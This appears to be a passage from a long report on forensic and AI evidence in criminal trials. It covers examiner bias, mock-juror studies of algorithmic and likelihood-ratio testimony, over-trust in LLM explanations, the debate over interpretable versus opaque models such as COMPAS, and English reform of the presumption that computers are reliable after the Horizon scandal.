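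Training doesn't seem to remove this kind of influence. In a study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently when they knew one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. In a third, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally.

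A suspect's criminal record is no reason to think that two faces match, so adding case details to an explanation may make it seem more complete without helping examiners compare the faces. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and biographies and shuffling the candidates. Alternatively, examiners could record a decision first, see the scores afterwards, and document any change. A defence lawyer could then check whether the examiner identified the face before or after learning that the system had given it a high score.

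### When a person and a program judge the same face

Police agencies often present human review as the safeguard against a wrong match. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested this safeguard by giving people a simulated face recognition system, more than 90% accurate, to help them decide whether two photographs showed the same person. People did considerably better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy.

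The reviewers trusted the system too much in some cases and too little in others, so telling them to trust it more would have reduced one kind of mistake but made the other worse. Reviewing the results of a police search would usually be harder, because all the candidates are lookalikes.

People can still improve accuracy if they judge independently. In a study reported by the University of New South Wales (2018), individuals' accuracy ranged from about 50%, close to guessing, to 100%. Combining several examiners' opinions was more accurate than relying on one. The best results came from combining one examiner's responses with those of the best algorithm.

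A simple way to combine an examiner's judgment with an algorithm's is to average their ratings. If the examiner gives a pair +1, for "probably the same person", and the algorithm gives it −3, the average is −1, which does not count as a match. Averaging works well when the two make different mistakes. An examiner who sees the algorithm's answer first may repeat its mistakes, which makes the second opinion much less useful than it appears. This is a reason to record the examiner's judgment before revealing the algorithm's score.

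### Mock jurors and a bullet-matching algorithm

Jurors rarely see a program's output themselves and instead hear a witness describe it. In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas (2023) studied how a witness might describe an algorithm that compares the scratches a gun barrel leaves on bullets. The algorithm scans each bullet, turns the scratches into a profile and uses a random forest to score the similarity of two profiles from 0 to 1.

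The analysis covered 569 American adults who read testimony about an attempted robbery. The only evidence linking the defendant to the scene was a comparison between a bullet and a gun from his car. An examiner testified that the bullet came from the gun, that it did not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Some participants also read about the algorithm, including testimony from a person who had helped develop it. Some versions had pictures and charts.

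The examiner's conclusion had a large effect on verdicts:

| Examiner's conclusion | Participants who would convict |
|---|---|
| Bullet came from the gun | 112 of 182 (62%) |
| Inconclusive | 13 of 191 (7%) |
| Bullet did not come from the gun | 10 of 196 (5%) |

Adding the algorithm made little visible difference to how likely people thought Cole was to be guilty. They also showed no sign of mistaking the match score for a probability, by treating 0.989 as a 98.9% chance that Cole did it. They reported understanding the algorithm less well than the examiner's own comparison.

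The ratings of reliability are much harder to interpret. When asked how reliable the examiner's comparison was, 508 of the 569 participants chose one of the top two points on a seven-point scale. Rogers and Vanderplas compare this to an exam on which the class averages 95, which can't distinguish the excellent students from the fairly good ones. If almost everybody already considers the examiner highly reliable, an algorithm or a chart has little room to raise the rating. These questions, with this testimony, therefore couldn't measure whether algorithms and pictures affect jurors.

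Rogers and Vanderplas plan to make the evidence easier to doubt, for instance with tougher cross-examination about error rates. The study is also limited because the algorithm always agreed with the examiner. Courts would learn more from a disagreement, in which jurors had to decide whether to believe the examiner or accept the algorithm's score. Participants also read the transcript individually, did not deliberate, and saw no other evidence in the case.

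A striking number of people rated the comparison as highly reliable after reading about it for a few minutes. Lack of trust was hardly a problem in this experiment, so an explanation that only reassured jurors would have been of little use.

### What jurors make of a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is meant to show jurors how strong the evidence is, but it only helps if they respond differently to different ratios. In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, Perkins describes how the psychologist Kristy Martire tested this with simulated reports. Mock jurors read a ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000, or the equivalent wording recommended by a forensic association. They then reported how the evidence had changed their view of the defendant's guilt.

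When people were given a likelihood ratio of 4.5, they became slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty, which is correct because a ratio of 4.5 counts against the defendant. When they were told the evidence was "weak or limited", more than half became less inclined to think so. They may have assumed that the case must be poor if this was the prosecution's best evidence. That is a sensible way to judge a whole case, but this piece of evidence should still have made guilt seem more likely.

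At the other end, jurors treated likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 as about equally incriminating. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 1,000 before the evidence, a ratio of 450 would raise the probability of guilt to 31% and a ratio of 495,000 to 99.8%, assuming the evidence bears directly on guilt. A juror who can't tell the two apart might convict in the first case or acquit in the second.

Rogers and Vanderplas summarise an earlier experiment by Brandon Garrett and colleagues with a similar result. Jurors heard that a fingerprint's features were more probable if the suspect had left the print, by a factor that ranged from 10 to 100,000. Their estimates of the chance that he had left it did not vary significantly with that factor. If jurors react the same way to DNA evidence, the gap between STRmix's 24 and TrueAllele's 1.2 million might have mattered less to a jury than to the experts.

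In an experiment by Jonathan Koehler, also summarised by Rogers and Vanderplas, people were more likely to believe that a suspect was the source of some DNA when the match statistic was given as a probability rather than a frequency. Participants also had to work out how many people in a population of 500,000 would match, which would be 500 for a frequency of 1 in 1,000, for example. About 61% of those shown a frequency got it right, compared with 42% of those shown a probability. Thinking about 500 other people who match is a good defence against the prosecutor's fallacy, so a report that gives this count in plain words could be more useful than one that gives only the ratio.

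These were simulations. A real jury could ask questions or include somebody who is good with numbers, and lawyers would argue about what the figures meant. But a lawyer can just as easily explain a ratio badly, and none of the experiments suggests that people understand the ratio without an explanation.

### A satisfying expert

Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, studied the person giving the explanation. Across three studies, 1,853 mock jurors read about a patrol officer accused of murder. An expert testified that DNA from the handle of the victim's car door matched the officer's. The researchers varied the expert's degree, gender and contact with the evidence, and asked participants how satisfying they found the explanation.

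Satisfaction was the only characteristic that predicted verdicts in all three studies. In the first, each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.88, which would raise a juror's chance of voting guilty from, for example, 50% to 65%. The multiplier was 1.53 in the second study and 1.44 in the third.

This doesn't prove that good explanations cause convictions. Participants gave their verdicts before they rated the explanation, so those who had just voted guilty might have felt more satisfied with testimony that supported their vote. Gittings and colleagues therefore varied the delivery in their third study, which had 738 participants. One expert spoke clearly and confidently, while another gave the same conclusion and basis in a hesitant, casual way. Participants rated the clear speaker as more expert. Those who perceived more expertise were more likely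 to vote guilty, but the change in delivery had no significant overall effect on verdicts.

The hesitant expert still scored 5.67 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 6.06 for the fluent one, so this was a weak test. A larger difference in delivery might have changed verdicts. Fluency alone changed how much people thought the expert knew, and this is the finding that applies most directly to AI evidence. A program that writes smooth reports could also make its user seem more knowledgeable, whether or not the analysis was sound. No version of the testimony contained a mistake, so the studies don't show whether a satisfying explanation makes mistakes harder to spot.

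Judges may have these difficulties too. Gittings and colleagues cite research in which both judges and jurors had trouble telling sound science from flawed science. A higher court can usually review a judge's reasons for admitting or excluding evidence, unlike a jury's reasoning, and this provides some protection.

### Checking facts that a language model has extracted

Investigators who use a language model to search a phone's data can check its answers by reading either its explanation or the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two with 162 American adults. Participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search method ranked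 most relevant, and the third saw an explanation from a language model.

The explanation group accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were correct. The article group accepted 71.5% and the paragraph group 64.7%. The next table converts the reported averages into approximate results for 100 answers.

| What people could read | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Time per answer |
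|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 64 | 8 | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 59 | 6 | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 69 | 18 | 25 seconds |

This is very close to the invented example at the start. Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with the explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant. But people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as the others. They were just as confident in their judgments and trusted the AI system more. The problem was worst for answers that summarised several parts of an article.

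The experiment's design probably made the explanations more harmful. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes called a wrong one incorrect anyway. Participants were therefore relying on a check that was not really independent. A forensic tool that prompts a model to justify its own output would create the same problem, while one that prompts it for evidence against the output might do better.

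Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested that idea in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, earning a small bonus for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

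| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust, and write that reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased it compared with no explanation. But in their figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute that result to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

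The figures do support a narrower criticism. An argument for the answer made people much more willing to accept right answers, but also slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 of them, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is roughly seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations deserve a larger test, especially since a court already hears arguments from both sides when the defence can afford an expert.

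People were poor judges of which explanations worked. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful 83% of the time. When they found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time.

These participants could not check the answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people can open two evidence documents from the same screen. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the system's uncertainty, or only the verdict and a certainty score. They could use the verdict or ask for more research.

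People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Nearly everyone opened some of the evidence. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. This is a good reason to show an investigator the original message beside the answer instead of a link to it.

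Explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Of those who saw only a verdict and a score, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received an explanation. Reading less did no measurable harm when there were two short documents and the explanation drew on both. But an investigator searching a seized phone who stops reading after a good explanation would be less likely to find a message that contradicts the answer.

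## Two proposals: interpretable models or tested accuracy

Since explanations often fail to help people catch a tool's mistakes, a court might instead insist on models simple enough for people to check, or accept a model that nobody can follow as long as tests show it to be reliable. The law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, both at Duke University, argue for interpretable models. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, and three scientists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute argue for relying on evidence of reliability.

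### The case for a right to interpretable AI

Garrett and Rudin argue in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), and at greater length in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), that legislatures should require interpretable ("glass box") AI for most police uses that could help to investigate and convict someone. The government could still use a black box if it showed something like a compelling state interest. National security might qualify, though independent researchers should still vet the model. A new system might also qualify if it had a large advantage in accuracy that no interpretable model could match. They take no position on whether the criminal justice system should use AI at all.

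Garrett and Rudin call it a myth, at least for tabular data, that a simpler model makes more mistakes, which is what critics of such a rule usually assume. Tabular data are facts that fit in a spreadsheet, such as age and number of convictions. On such data, they write, most modern methods are about equally accurate, and they cite a theory that explains why. Whether the police arrest someone in the next two years depends partly on chance, such as whether a patrol car passes. No model can predict that part, so many different models have about the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

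Developers can also improve a model more easily if they can understand it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, then finding and correcting faults in the data.

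Rudin also rejects the compromise of keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong one time in ten, and its users can't tell when. Garrett and Rudin add that explanations tend to fail on borderline cases, where people need them most, and that even a wrong explanation can give the black box more authority.

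This argument doesn't hold for every explanation. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's counterfactual about 98 and 96 alleles, for example, was true of its model, and an analyst could act on it without an explanation of the whole calculation. Rudin separately objects that such counterfactuals don't help people take account of circumstances outside the database.

### COMPAS and a rule list for one person

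COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, is the best-known example in this debate. It is not a forensic tool, but American courts use it in decisions about people's liberty, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that basing a sentence on a COMPAS score violated due process. According to Garrett and Rudin, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim, emphasising that the program was proprietary and that judges had discretion in using it. The court did require a written warning to sentencing judges, including a caution that the score relies on data about groups, but the warning does not enable a judge to check an individual defendant's score.

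Rudin compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

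Suppose Smith, the suspect in the shoe example, is 22, and his record lists two prior offences. Rule 1 doesn't apply because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, so the model predicts an arrest. Smith then notices that one of the offences belongs to another man with the same name. With one prior offence, neither rule 2 nor rule 3 applies, and the prediction changes to no arrest. He can work this out without an expert, the source code or a court order.

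Smith's lawyer could also challenge the rules themselves, for example by pointing out that the same two offences would not have affected the prediction if Smith had been 24. Rule 1 predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no criminal record. A judge who finds that unreasonable can ignore the prediction, but nobody in court would know if COMPAS contained a similar rule.

On the Broward County data, the four rules and COMPAS had similar rates of right and wrong predictions. But COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, which leaves much more room for typing mistakes. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is:

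130 entries: 1 − 0.99^130 = 73%

3 entries: 1 − 0.99^3 = 3%

Not every mistake changes the score, and Rudin's 1% is an illustration rather than a measured rate. But criminal justice data is often poor. Garrett and Rudin cite Virginia's sentencing commission, which found that the type of drug was missing in 49% of drug cases and a description of the injury was missing in 37% of assault cases. They also report that Broward County apparently used the wrong COMPAS score for years, one designed for parole rather than pretrial decisions.

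Secrecy also makes it harder to criticise COMPAS fairly. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS using race, among other things, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it. She thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race.

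COMPAS is good evidence against secrecy but weaker evidence against complexity because, as Rudin notes, it would be interpretable if the company published it. The same is true of some other examples. Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that New York's DNA program, FST, was a black box only because the city refused to disclose the code. They also describe simple mathematical errors in the statistics that the FBI used for more than fifteen years to calculate the strength of DNA matches. Outsiders couldn't detect these errors because the bureau hadn't published its figures. Disclosure could have exposed all of these problems without restricting the kind of model used.

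The comparison with COMPAS also undermines their claim that nobody can assess whether AI provides real benefits until it is interpretable. Researchers who never saw COMPAS's formula measured how often it was right and showed that four rules did as well.

### The case for relying on an opaque model

Tests like that are central to *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024), which asks when a court has good grounds for believing an algorithm's output, whether or not anybody can explain it. Durán and colleagues argue that an output deserves belief if the process behind it is reliable, a view they call computational reliabilism. People can look for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, and the paper sorts these into three types.

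| Type of indicator | What to look for | Example for face comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Tests with known answers, representative data, well-built software | Tests on images like those in the case |
| Scientific | Established knowledge that the task is possible | Faces contain information that identifies people |
| Social | Peer review, debate, standards, certified experts | Other examiners can object that the lighting was unsuitable |

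They compare an expert who uses AI to someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast. The person doesn't need to understand meteorology, only to have good reason to trust the people who do. The analogy is helpful, but forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. A forensic examiner may never learn whether the suspect was the man in the video, so the AI's accuracy has to be checked on samples with known answers.

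High accuracy in such tests is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported that a neural network could distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces with about 90% accuracy. The photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and the others from the web, so the network may have learned to recognise the source of a photograph. No sound theory would allow anyone to read criminality from a face, either. Durán and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation wouldn't have helped, since attributing the result to, say, the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose wouldn't have made the conclusion any more believable.

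*Beyond transparency* (2025) takes this further, arguing that access to the workings of such an algorithm would justify the belief that a suspect is a criminal, while computational reliabilism would classify the algorithm as unreliable. This seems an unfair criticism of transparency, because seeing the calculation doesn't oblige anyone to believe the result, as rule 1 in the COMPAS alternative shows. If a lawyer could show a judge that a program classified her client as a criminal because of his nose, the judge would have an excellent reason to reject the result.

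### Turning a similarity score into evidence

Durán and colleagues apply their argument to software that compares faces and voices. They write that in most forensic fields, no statistical model is both explainable and able to produce a suitable likelihood ratio. Neural networks can produce one, and in tests they have recognised faces better than people. A laboratory can also test a program on thousands of pairs, which is impractical with a human examiner, and a program is less susceptible to being biased by other information about the case.

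The network only produces a similarity score, like the 93 in Robert Dillon's case. To turn it into a likelihood ratio, the laboratory collects pairs of images taken in conditions like those of the case, for which it knows whether both faces belong to the same person. It then compares how often that score occurs in same-person pairs and in different-person pairs. The figures in this example are invented.

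| Images in the test set | Same-person pairs scoring 92–94 | Different-person pairs scoring 92–94 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs | 400 of 10,000 | 2 of 10,000 | 200 |
| As blurred as the case image | 600 of 10,000 | 30 of 10,000 | 20 |

A laboratory that tested the network on sharp photographs when the case image was blurred would overstate the strength of the evidence tenfold, even if the network worked perfectly. The expert's choice of test set therefore matters as much as the algorithm. A defence lawyer could challenge that choice without knowing anything about neural networks, provided the laboratory disclosed or at least described the images.

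Voice comparison works in a similar way. The examiner selects recordings of known speakers that match the case in language, background noise and type of microphone. The examiner uses some of them for calibration, which converts scores into likelihood ratios, and the rest to check how well the ratios perform. Durán and colleagues warn that if the examiner overlooks a relevant condition, both sets can be wrong in the same way, and the check will then seem to confirm a misleading ratio.

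### The 2016 advisers' report

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had already applied similar reasoning to human experts in the 2016 report that the judges in the Pickett case later relied on. A fingerprint examiner cannot fully describe how she decides that two prints match, so her mind is also a kind of black box. The council said that the way to establish the validity of such methods was to give many examiners samples with known answers and count their mistakes.

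This strengthens the case for opaque models. If courts accept examiners who can't fully explain their comparisons, it would be odd to reject a program that makes fewer errors just because nobody can explain it. Examiners can point to a scar or a ridge, but those who reversed their own judgments after hearing about a confession would presumably have given such reasons both times.

The advisers, however, were stricter than Durán and his colleagues. They said that neither experience nor good professional practice could substitute for evidence of accuracy. Durán's group allows strong grounds of one type to make up for missing grounds of another. If a company keeps its software secret, for instance, the group suggests putting more weight on social indicators and giving experts a specific weight in the final decision.

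This is a weak part of their proposal. Hair comparison had trained practitioners and a long history in court, but it contributed to many of the wrongful convictions that John Morgan studied. Hundreds of police agencies had used Cybercheck, but its reports should still have failed the technical and scientific tests because nobody had established that the method worked. Durán and colleagues recognise that a few indicators could have too much influence, a danger they call the "tyranny of the few". They also admit that people may disagree about how much weight each indicator deserves, with no objective way to settle it.

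### Whether simple models can match neural networks

Garrett and Rudin say neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data, such as images and sound, and they do not claim that an index card of rules could compare faces. For such data, they recommend networks designed to show part of their working. Their example is a 2019 study in which a network identified birds as accurately as opaque networks did, and also showed which parts of the picture it had compared with parts of its training pictures. A user could see, for instance, that it had recognised a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap.

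A birdwatcher can check whether the cap is red, but a judge would learn less from a similar display for two blurred faces. Even if it showed that the network had compared the eyes, nobody could follow by hand how another part of the network calculated their similarity. Such a network is interpretable in a weaker sense than the rule list. Rudin accepts that the meaning of "interpretable" depends on the field, so a legal right to interpretability would need separate definitions for faces, voices and DNA.

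In March 2026 Garrett was still making the general claim that interpretable AI performs just as well as black box alternatives. According to Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), a mature body of research shows this, but the article gives no results for faces or voices. The theory about chance doesn't settle whether the claim holds for them either, because it applies to unpredictable events such as a future arrest. There is a definite answer to whether two photographs show the same man, and a network that can use more detail in a sharp image may be more accurate.

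Complex models also tend to gain more from large samples. *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box Counterparts?* explains that adding subtler effects to models trained on large samples generally makes them more accurate but harder to interpret. Babic and Cohen (2023) agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, calling the methods that produce them "insincere-by-design", but they also say that interpretable models involve real trade-offs in performance.

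The DNA tools give a more direct test, with mixed results. Estimating the number of contributors from summary features is a task that uses tabular data, and the simple decision tree was less accurate at it than the random forest, which is evidence against Garrett and Rudin's general rule. Rudin might object to the choice of tree, since she considers it unfair to judge interpretable models by older methods that don't search for the best small model. The results for deepNoC support her view that developers can build some interpretability into a neural network, since it was about as accurate with its extra estimates as without them.

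It would be better to answer the question separately for each tool. Rudin suggested in 2018 that the law could forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would let companies sell black boxes but require them to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A court would then know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by insisting on an interpretable model. But companies would have an incentive to test weak alternatives, so someone independent would need to choose the methods.

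### When the sample is unusual

A program with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for people like the defendant. Suppose a laboratory tests a voice comparison program on 2,000 pairs of recordings of different speakers. In 1,900 pairs, both speakers have a common accent, and in the other 100, both have a rare one.

| Accent | Pairs | False matches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
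| Common | 1,900 | 19 | 1% |
| Rare | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 2,000 | 39 | 2% |

An expert could truthfully tell the jury that the program's error rate is 2%, even though the rate is ten times higher for a defendant with the rare accent. New York's FST had a similar problem with complex DNA mixtures. Garrett and Rudin quote a 2019 ruling in which a judge noted that, for samples with four or more contributors, estimates of the chance of an incorrect conclusion exceeded 50%. The 2016 advisers accepted probabilistic genotyping only for mixtures of three people in which the minor contributor had left at least 20% of the DNA.

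Durán and colleagues agree that the test data must resemble the case, and they give a similar example, a program tested only on native speakers of American English. But the more closely a laboratory tries to match its test recordings to the case, the fewer it will find. If it has only 20 suitable pairs and the program gets them all right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the laboratory would have to include that uncertainty in an honest report.

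The usual summary measures can also hide a rare but very serious error. One measure that Durán and colleagues recommend is the log likelihood ratio cost:

cost = ½ × [average of log2(1 + 1/LR) for same-person pairs + average of log2(1 + LR) for different-person pairs]

A perfect program scores 0, and a program that always gives an uninformative ratio of 1 scores 1. Suppose a program gives every same-person pair a ratio of 1,000. It gives 999 out of 1,000 different-person pairs a ratio of 1/1,000, but it gives the last one a ratio of a million in favour of a match. This program scores about 0.01, which looks excellent, although one innocent person faces apparently overwhelming evidence. A graph of all the ratios would reveal that pair. A court should therefore see the worst results as well as the average.

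Garrett and Rudin make the related point that a black box may work on average but fail in a particular case, and that US evidence rules require judges to consider both. An interpretable model makes this easier because an expert can follow how it handled the sample and may notice, for example, that it treated a cough as speech. But the expert still needs tests to know how often the model gets this kind of sample wrong.

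*Beyond transparency* defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. That is far too low a standard for a conviction. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that judging reliability requires considering the ethical stakes and the people involved. By that reasoning, a voice program might be reliable enough to help police choose which recordings to examine first, but not to identify a kidnapper at trial.

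### What a defendant is owed besides accuracy

Even a perfectly accurate program might not give a defendant a fair trial. Garrett argues from due process, and he and Rudin also rely on the right to confront witnesses. A defence lawyer can't usefully cross-examine an expert who doesn't know why the program reached its conclusion.

Some people in the justice system share this view. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* describes interviews about whether opaque AI could create constitutional problems. Two participants had concerns but did not think courts would generally exclude evidence from opaque AI altogether. A third would exclude it if nobody could understand the design, because "ultimately the law depends on reason, not on assumptions". That participant also wanted to know the error rate, but did not consider it enough.

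Durán and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that being able to explain an algorithm fully would increase the grounds for believing it. They also mention the legal question of whether the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights requires explainable methods, which could defeat their whole argument. Their theory is about when a belief is justified, but a court can have good grounds for believing something it has no right to use against a defendant.

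However, a defendant can answer evidence without following every step of a calculation. Smith could show that the laboratory tested its voice program on telephone calls, while the recording in his case came from a doorbell camera. He could also run the program on his brother's voice and get an equally high ratio. Schmidt and Blatt argue that justification must be available to the person relying on the result, which usually means dividing the work among institutions. A juror who can't assess a neural network can still follow two experts arguing about doorbell cameras. But the defendant has a real opportunity to respond only if his side has an expert too.

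### Disclosure and independent testing

A third view is that courts should care less about a model's form than about who can examine it. In Governing's *Courtroom algorithms must have transparent decision making*, Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts could use the protective orders that already guard trade secrets in civil cases. She says someone facing prison or death should get at least as much access to information as someone defending a contract dispute. The law professor Erin Murphy, whom Garrett and Rudin quote, would exclude statistical evidence from DNA software if its operators refused to reveal the code.

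*When algorithms testify* reaches a similar conclusion about AI in DNA analysis. It calls the expert report the most important part of criminal proceedings, because the people who decide cases are not scientists. The other side should receive the methods and findings, including information that favours the defendant.

This approach suits many of the disputed tools better than a rule about interpretability. In the California drug case, for example, reruns of STRmix explained much of the gap between the two results. The defence can also use a working copy to test the exact sample in dispute, which it can't do with a published average. The approach also avoids the need to decide whether a network that highlights parts of a face counts as interpretable.

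But access can come too late or cost too much. Francisco Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention while seeking information about the face recognition search that had identified him, according to Duke Law. Garrett and Rudin note that judges sometimes refuse poor defendants the money to hire an expert, and that most defendants face pressure to plead guilty long before any testing could happen. An interpretable model is therefore a much better choice where it works as well. Smith could correct his criminal record at a bail hearing in five minutes, while testing a secret score might take months.

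No such shortcut exists for faces and voices, but an independent laboratory could do most of the testing before police bought a program, then publish the results for every defendant to use. Duke Law reports that Garrett and Rudin are now writing an article about the failure to test AI systems. Garrett told the university that governments could have avoided "a lot of pain and suffering and expense" by testing the systems in advance. He now recommends AI that is both interpretable and well tested. General tests still can't cover every doorbell camera or rare accent, so a defendant with an unusual sample would need the program, the laboratory's list of test recordings, and money for an expert to run new tests.

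## Laws on machine evidence in England, the United States and the European Union

A defendant can insist on tests, records or an explanation only if the law obliges somebody to provide them. English courts presume that a computer was working correctly. In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a rule that would require proof that an AI result is reliable. The European Union has adopted a limited right to an explanation. One way to compare these laws is to ask whether each would have forced anyone to give reasons to the accused in the face recognition arrests and the Cybercheck prosecutions.

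### The English presumption

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer used to produce evidence was operating correctly at the time. In a foreword to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the minister Sarah Sackman summarised this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

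Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred courts from accepting a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless the prosecution, or any other party relying on the document, showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

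This requirement was easy to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in *R v Shephard* that a store detective could vouch for a shop's tills without being a computer expert. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. The commission thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or caused by people entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption began to apply in 2000.

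Suppose a program shows £5,000 missing from a shop that Smith manages. Under section 69, the prosecutor needed evidence that the program was working before using the figure. Smith must now find some sign of a fault first because of the presumption, but the records that might contain one belong to his employer or the software company.

### Horizon

Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999 to record sales and calculate how much cash each branch should hold. If the cash fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. The Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people for offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data.

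In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 sub-postmasters' convictions in a single ruling in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds more by statute.

Horizon comes up in debates about AI because it was a black box to the defendants, even though the software could be explained. A programmer with the right records could trace a false shortfall to a faulty transaction, but the defendants didn't have those records. The presumption let prosecutors use the figures without first proving that they were reliable. If a court applied the same presumption to a neural network, the defendant would have even less chance of finding the fault.

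The presumption was only part of the problem. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed in its existing duty to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, so nobody tested the software in their cases.

### Reform since January 2025

The government published its call for evidence on January 21, 2025. It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and what made it hard to rebut. It also proposed that any reform cover only evidence that software generates, not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

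| Inside the proposed reform | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Accounting programs such as Horizon | Text messages, emails and social media posts |
| Automated detection of fraud or plagiarism | Digital photographs and video |
| Automated reports based on entries in devices, such as those hospital staff carry | Breathalyser readings |
| Other output of AI and algorithms | Reports of data extracted from phones |

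This distinction would work well for some tools. The reform would cover a similarity score calculated from security footage, but not the footage itself. A copy of a phone's messages would not be covered, but an AI tool's ranking of them presumably would be. Excluding breathalysers is harder to justify, because they calculate a reading instead of just recording one. The government may have had practical reasons for excluding them, since it noted that large numbers of prosecutions for driving offences depend on computer evidence.

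The call closed on April 15, 2025. Some members of the House of Lords had lost patience by March 10, 2026, when they returned to the subject during a debate on the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces part of the debate. Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said ministers seemed to have put the question in the "too hard to deal with" category.

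Lord Beamish also described a dispute over Capture, a floppy-disk program that some post offices used before Horizon. He said the program was wrong. The first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal even though the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

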